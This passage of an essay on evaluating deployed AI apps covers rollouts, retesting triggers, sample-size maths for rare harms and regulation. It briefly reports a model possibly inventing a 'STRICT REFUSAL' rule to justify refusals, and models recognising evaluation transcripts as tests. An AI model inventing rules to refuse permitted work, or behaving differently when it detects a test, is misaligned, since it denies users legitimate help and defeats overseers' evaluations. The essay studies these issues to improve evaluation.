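Replaying conversations works less well for a new interface, because people may write different things to an app that remembers them. The provider therefore needs to randomly assign real people to the old and new apps. The medical trial is a good reason not to use simulated users instead. The provider's experiment must also be large enough to allow for differences between people. In a study of biological attack planning cited by CSET, participants' expertise was more likely to affect their success than access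 to a model. For dangerous subjects, researchers can use a harmless stand-in. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, had testers try to make chatbots reveal television plots instead of private or dangerous information.

If these tests go well, the provider can release the feature to perhaps 1% of users and expand in stages, after deciding what result would stop the release. The first users should be chosen at random, because people who volunteer to try a memory feature may already use the app more heavily. A small release can't show what happens when a feature spreads quickly through sharing. Grok's edited photos advertised the tool to everyone who saw them, and a release to 1% of users might never have started that trend.

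At each stage, the provider should count harmful outcomes both per conversation and per user. If memory makes people talk to the model twice as often, the harm per person could double while the harm per conversation stays the same. The provider should also count attempted misuse, to see whether the feature is attracting misuse that the filters happen to be stopping for now.

Finally, the provider needs rules for when to test again. Abraham and Bucknall propose three kinds of trigger:

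| What happens | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| Capability or refusals change beyond a set threshold, or a new dangerous capability appears | Run a full evaluation again |
| Behaviour drifts measurably on a large set of prompts | Update the documentation |
| The provider changes a component, such as the system prompt, a filter or routing | Disclose the change within a fixed period |

They call their numerical thresholds illustrative. The last row is the weak point, because a prompt change leads to a full evaluation only if someone finds it has shifted the model's behaviour. A short automatic test after every component change would cover that gap without requiring a user trial each week. xAI says it normally runs such tests on Grok's prompts, so it also matters how good the tests are.

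A model that has passed a test should still be tested again. *Hair-Trigger Alignment* (2026) proves that tests of a model's visible answers can't guarantee it will stay aligned after an update. Regular retesting also makes sense because the requests a model receives change over time. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical misbehaviour varied more during one model's time in ChatGPT than between one model and the next, although OpenAI was also updating the system prompt during those periods.

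All of this assumes that the weights stay fixed between releases. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) considers models that would keep learning from their users. An evaluation of such a model would start going out of date as soon as people used it, so the initiative suggests retesting the model automatically once it has changed too much. In January 2026, the initiative thought leading models were still some way from learning like this at scale.

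### How many conversations a live test needs

Serious harms are rare, so measuring them takes far more data than measuring accuracy. Suppose 1 conversation in 10,000 is harmful in the old app and the provider wants to know whether the new one has raised this to 2. A usual standard is an 80% chance of detecting a real difference and a 5% chance of a false alarm when there is none. The number of conversations needed in each group is approximately

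*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

where *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen 5% and 80%. With *p*₁ = 0.0001 and *p*₂ = 0.0002, *n* is about 235,000, or 470,000 conversations altogether. The provider would expect about 24 harmful conversations in one group and 47 in the other.

| Rates to tell apart | Conversations needed in each group |
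|---|---|
| 21% and 33% | About 210 |
| 1 and 10 in 10,000 | About 10,600 |
| 1 and 2 in 10,000 | About 235,000 |
| 1 and 2 in 10 million | About 235 million |

The first row uses average failure rates on the AITA sycophancy test, so researchers could measure that gap between the API and the app from outside.

These figures assume that someone can identify every harmful conversation correctly. If an automatic grader also flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, the provider has to distinguish about 11 flags per 10,000 conversations from 12, which takes about 1.8 million conversations in each group. Several conversations with the same person also give less information than the same number with different people, so the provider would need even more.

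Only providers can run this test on live traffic. OpenAI could collect 470,000 conversations from a tiny fraction of ChatGPT's weekly users. An outside team running one conversation a minute in a single browser would need almost 11 months to collect as many, and its conversations wouldn't come from real users.

Outsiders can get a rougher picture from public data. Williams and colleagues repeated their forecasts with 100,000 conversations per model from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024. The average error was 2.44-fold, compared with 1.75-fold when they used recent ChatGPT data. The WildChat forecasts also correctly predicted which of two models would behave better in 64% of cases, against 50% for guessing. But even with perfect grading, a comparison using 100,000 conversations in each group would have only about a 45% chance of detecting a rise in a behavior's rate from 1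 to 2 in 10,000.

The last row of the table is a problem for providers too, because by the time an app has had enough conversations to measure the rate of a one-in-10-million catastrophe, the catastrophe may have happened. For harms that rare and severe, deliberately trying to make the model fail is more useful than waiting for ordinary users to encounter the failure.

### What stands in outsiders' way

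Even a small outside test may break a provider's rules. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied had terms that restricted benchmarking or plausibly could. Cohere forbade it explicitly, while OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI had broader clauses about competing products. A university team may not count as a competitor, but it might not want to risk losing its account. Anthropic cut off OpenAI's API access under such a clause in July 2025, and press reports mentioned benchmarking among Anthropic's concerns. Abraham and Bucknall want regulators to protect researchers who test systems in good faith and publish their methods.

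App tests are also costly, and hidden software can make the results hard to interpret. A LessWrong post, *The name is not the model*, describes two routes to what was nominally the same model. On one, about one in ten refusals cited a "STRICT REFUSAL" rule that wasn't in the system prompt. The model may have invented the rule, or hidden software may have added it, and a customer can't tell which.

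Models can also often recognise a test. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it identified at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Recognising a test doesn't mean behaving differently in it, but live traffic also has the advantage that models rarely mistake it for a test. Outsiders don't have access to that traffic.

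### What current rules ask for

European law sets one group of duties for developers of general-purpose models and another for systems in high-risk uses such as hiring. Abraham and Bucknall point out that the duties on general-purpose models apply mainly to the model itself, while many of the changes that users notice happen around it. EU rules use the terms "material" and "substantial" change without clearly defining how much behaviour must change. The European Commission has given an indicative threshold, but it is measured in computing power and applies mainly to further training, so a rewritten system prompt would not reach it, however much it changed the model's answers.

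This focus on the model has some exceptions. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires evaluations to have external validity, meaning the results should hold in real-world conditions. That gives regulators a reason to ask how a test relates to the product. The ban on nudification tools goes further and explicitly covers the interface.

US guidance is voluntary. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of NIST, published a draft of *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* in January 2026 and took comments until 31 March. It says automated benchmarks can't meet every objective and that CAISI expects to write guidelines for other kinds of tests. According to the Princeton comment, the draft already includes external validity among its principles and advises evaluators to qualify their claims. The researchers also want it to make repeated runs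 and varied conditions a basic requirement.

The International Network's July guidance is similarly narrow and leaves out trials with people, tests of agents and attempts to break safeguards. Official advice is therefore most detailed for the kind of test that reveals least about how people use a product.

NIST's ARIA programme (Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI) comes closer to an interface evaluation. Amironesei, Godil and colleagues, in *Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA)*, describe a pilot in which five organisations submitted seven applications. NIST tested them with fixed prompts, with people trying to break their rules, and with people using them normally. The report gives example risk scores for three applications, from 0 to 10, with higher numbers meaning more risk:

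| | Fixed prompts | People trying to break the rules | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planner | 0.72 | 2.88 | 2.36 |
| TV guide | 2.29 | 3.55 | 4.29 |
| Meal planner | 6.30 | 3.39 | 2.80 |

Fixed prompts made the travel planner look safer than it was in ordinary use, and made the meal planner look much riskier. The scores for human tests include the testers' own ratings, so they don't measure quite the same thing as the fixed-prompt scores. But the five questions that expert annotators answered for both fixed prompts and ordinary use give similar results. In ordinary use, they averaged 2.13 for the travel planner and 2.84 for the meal planner. The meal planner's fixed prompts included requests for burgers suitable for a coeliac patient and for a barbecue menu that was "the more raw, the better", which may be harder than what most people ask.

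All three columns come from tests of finished applications, so the pilot shows the effect of who writes the requests but doesn't compare an application with the model alone. A developer could therefore test the right product and still get a misleading result by choosing unrepresentative prompts.

NIST lists a planning manual for ARIA-style evaluations that its staff published in September 2026. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a separate draft framework from August that would help organisations design their own tests of AI systems. A NIST (2026) report on monitoring after release records repeated calls for guidance on field studies and incident tracking, so the methods for the later stages of an interface evaluation are still unsettled.

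Companies' documents deal mostly with new models. Abraham and Bucknall found that six of the nine developers documented substantial retesting for major releases. But the ICML study found that public documentation doesn't consistently explain which changes in behaviour lead to a new evaluation. A reader usually can't tell whether a new memory feature or a rewritten system prompt would lead to one.

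Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the company ran its evaluations on the final released version. For some dangerous capabilities, though, the card reports the highest score from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards. That is the right choice for estimating the worst misuse, but it doesn't describe what app users will get. SecureBio's tests of GPT-6.2 Astra with different sets of safeguards show that a company can arrange both kinds of measurement before release. With little extra work, companies could also list in each system card the app features they tested and the changes that would make them test again.
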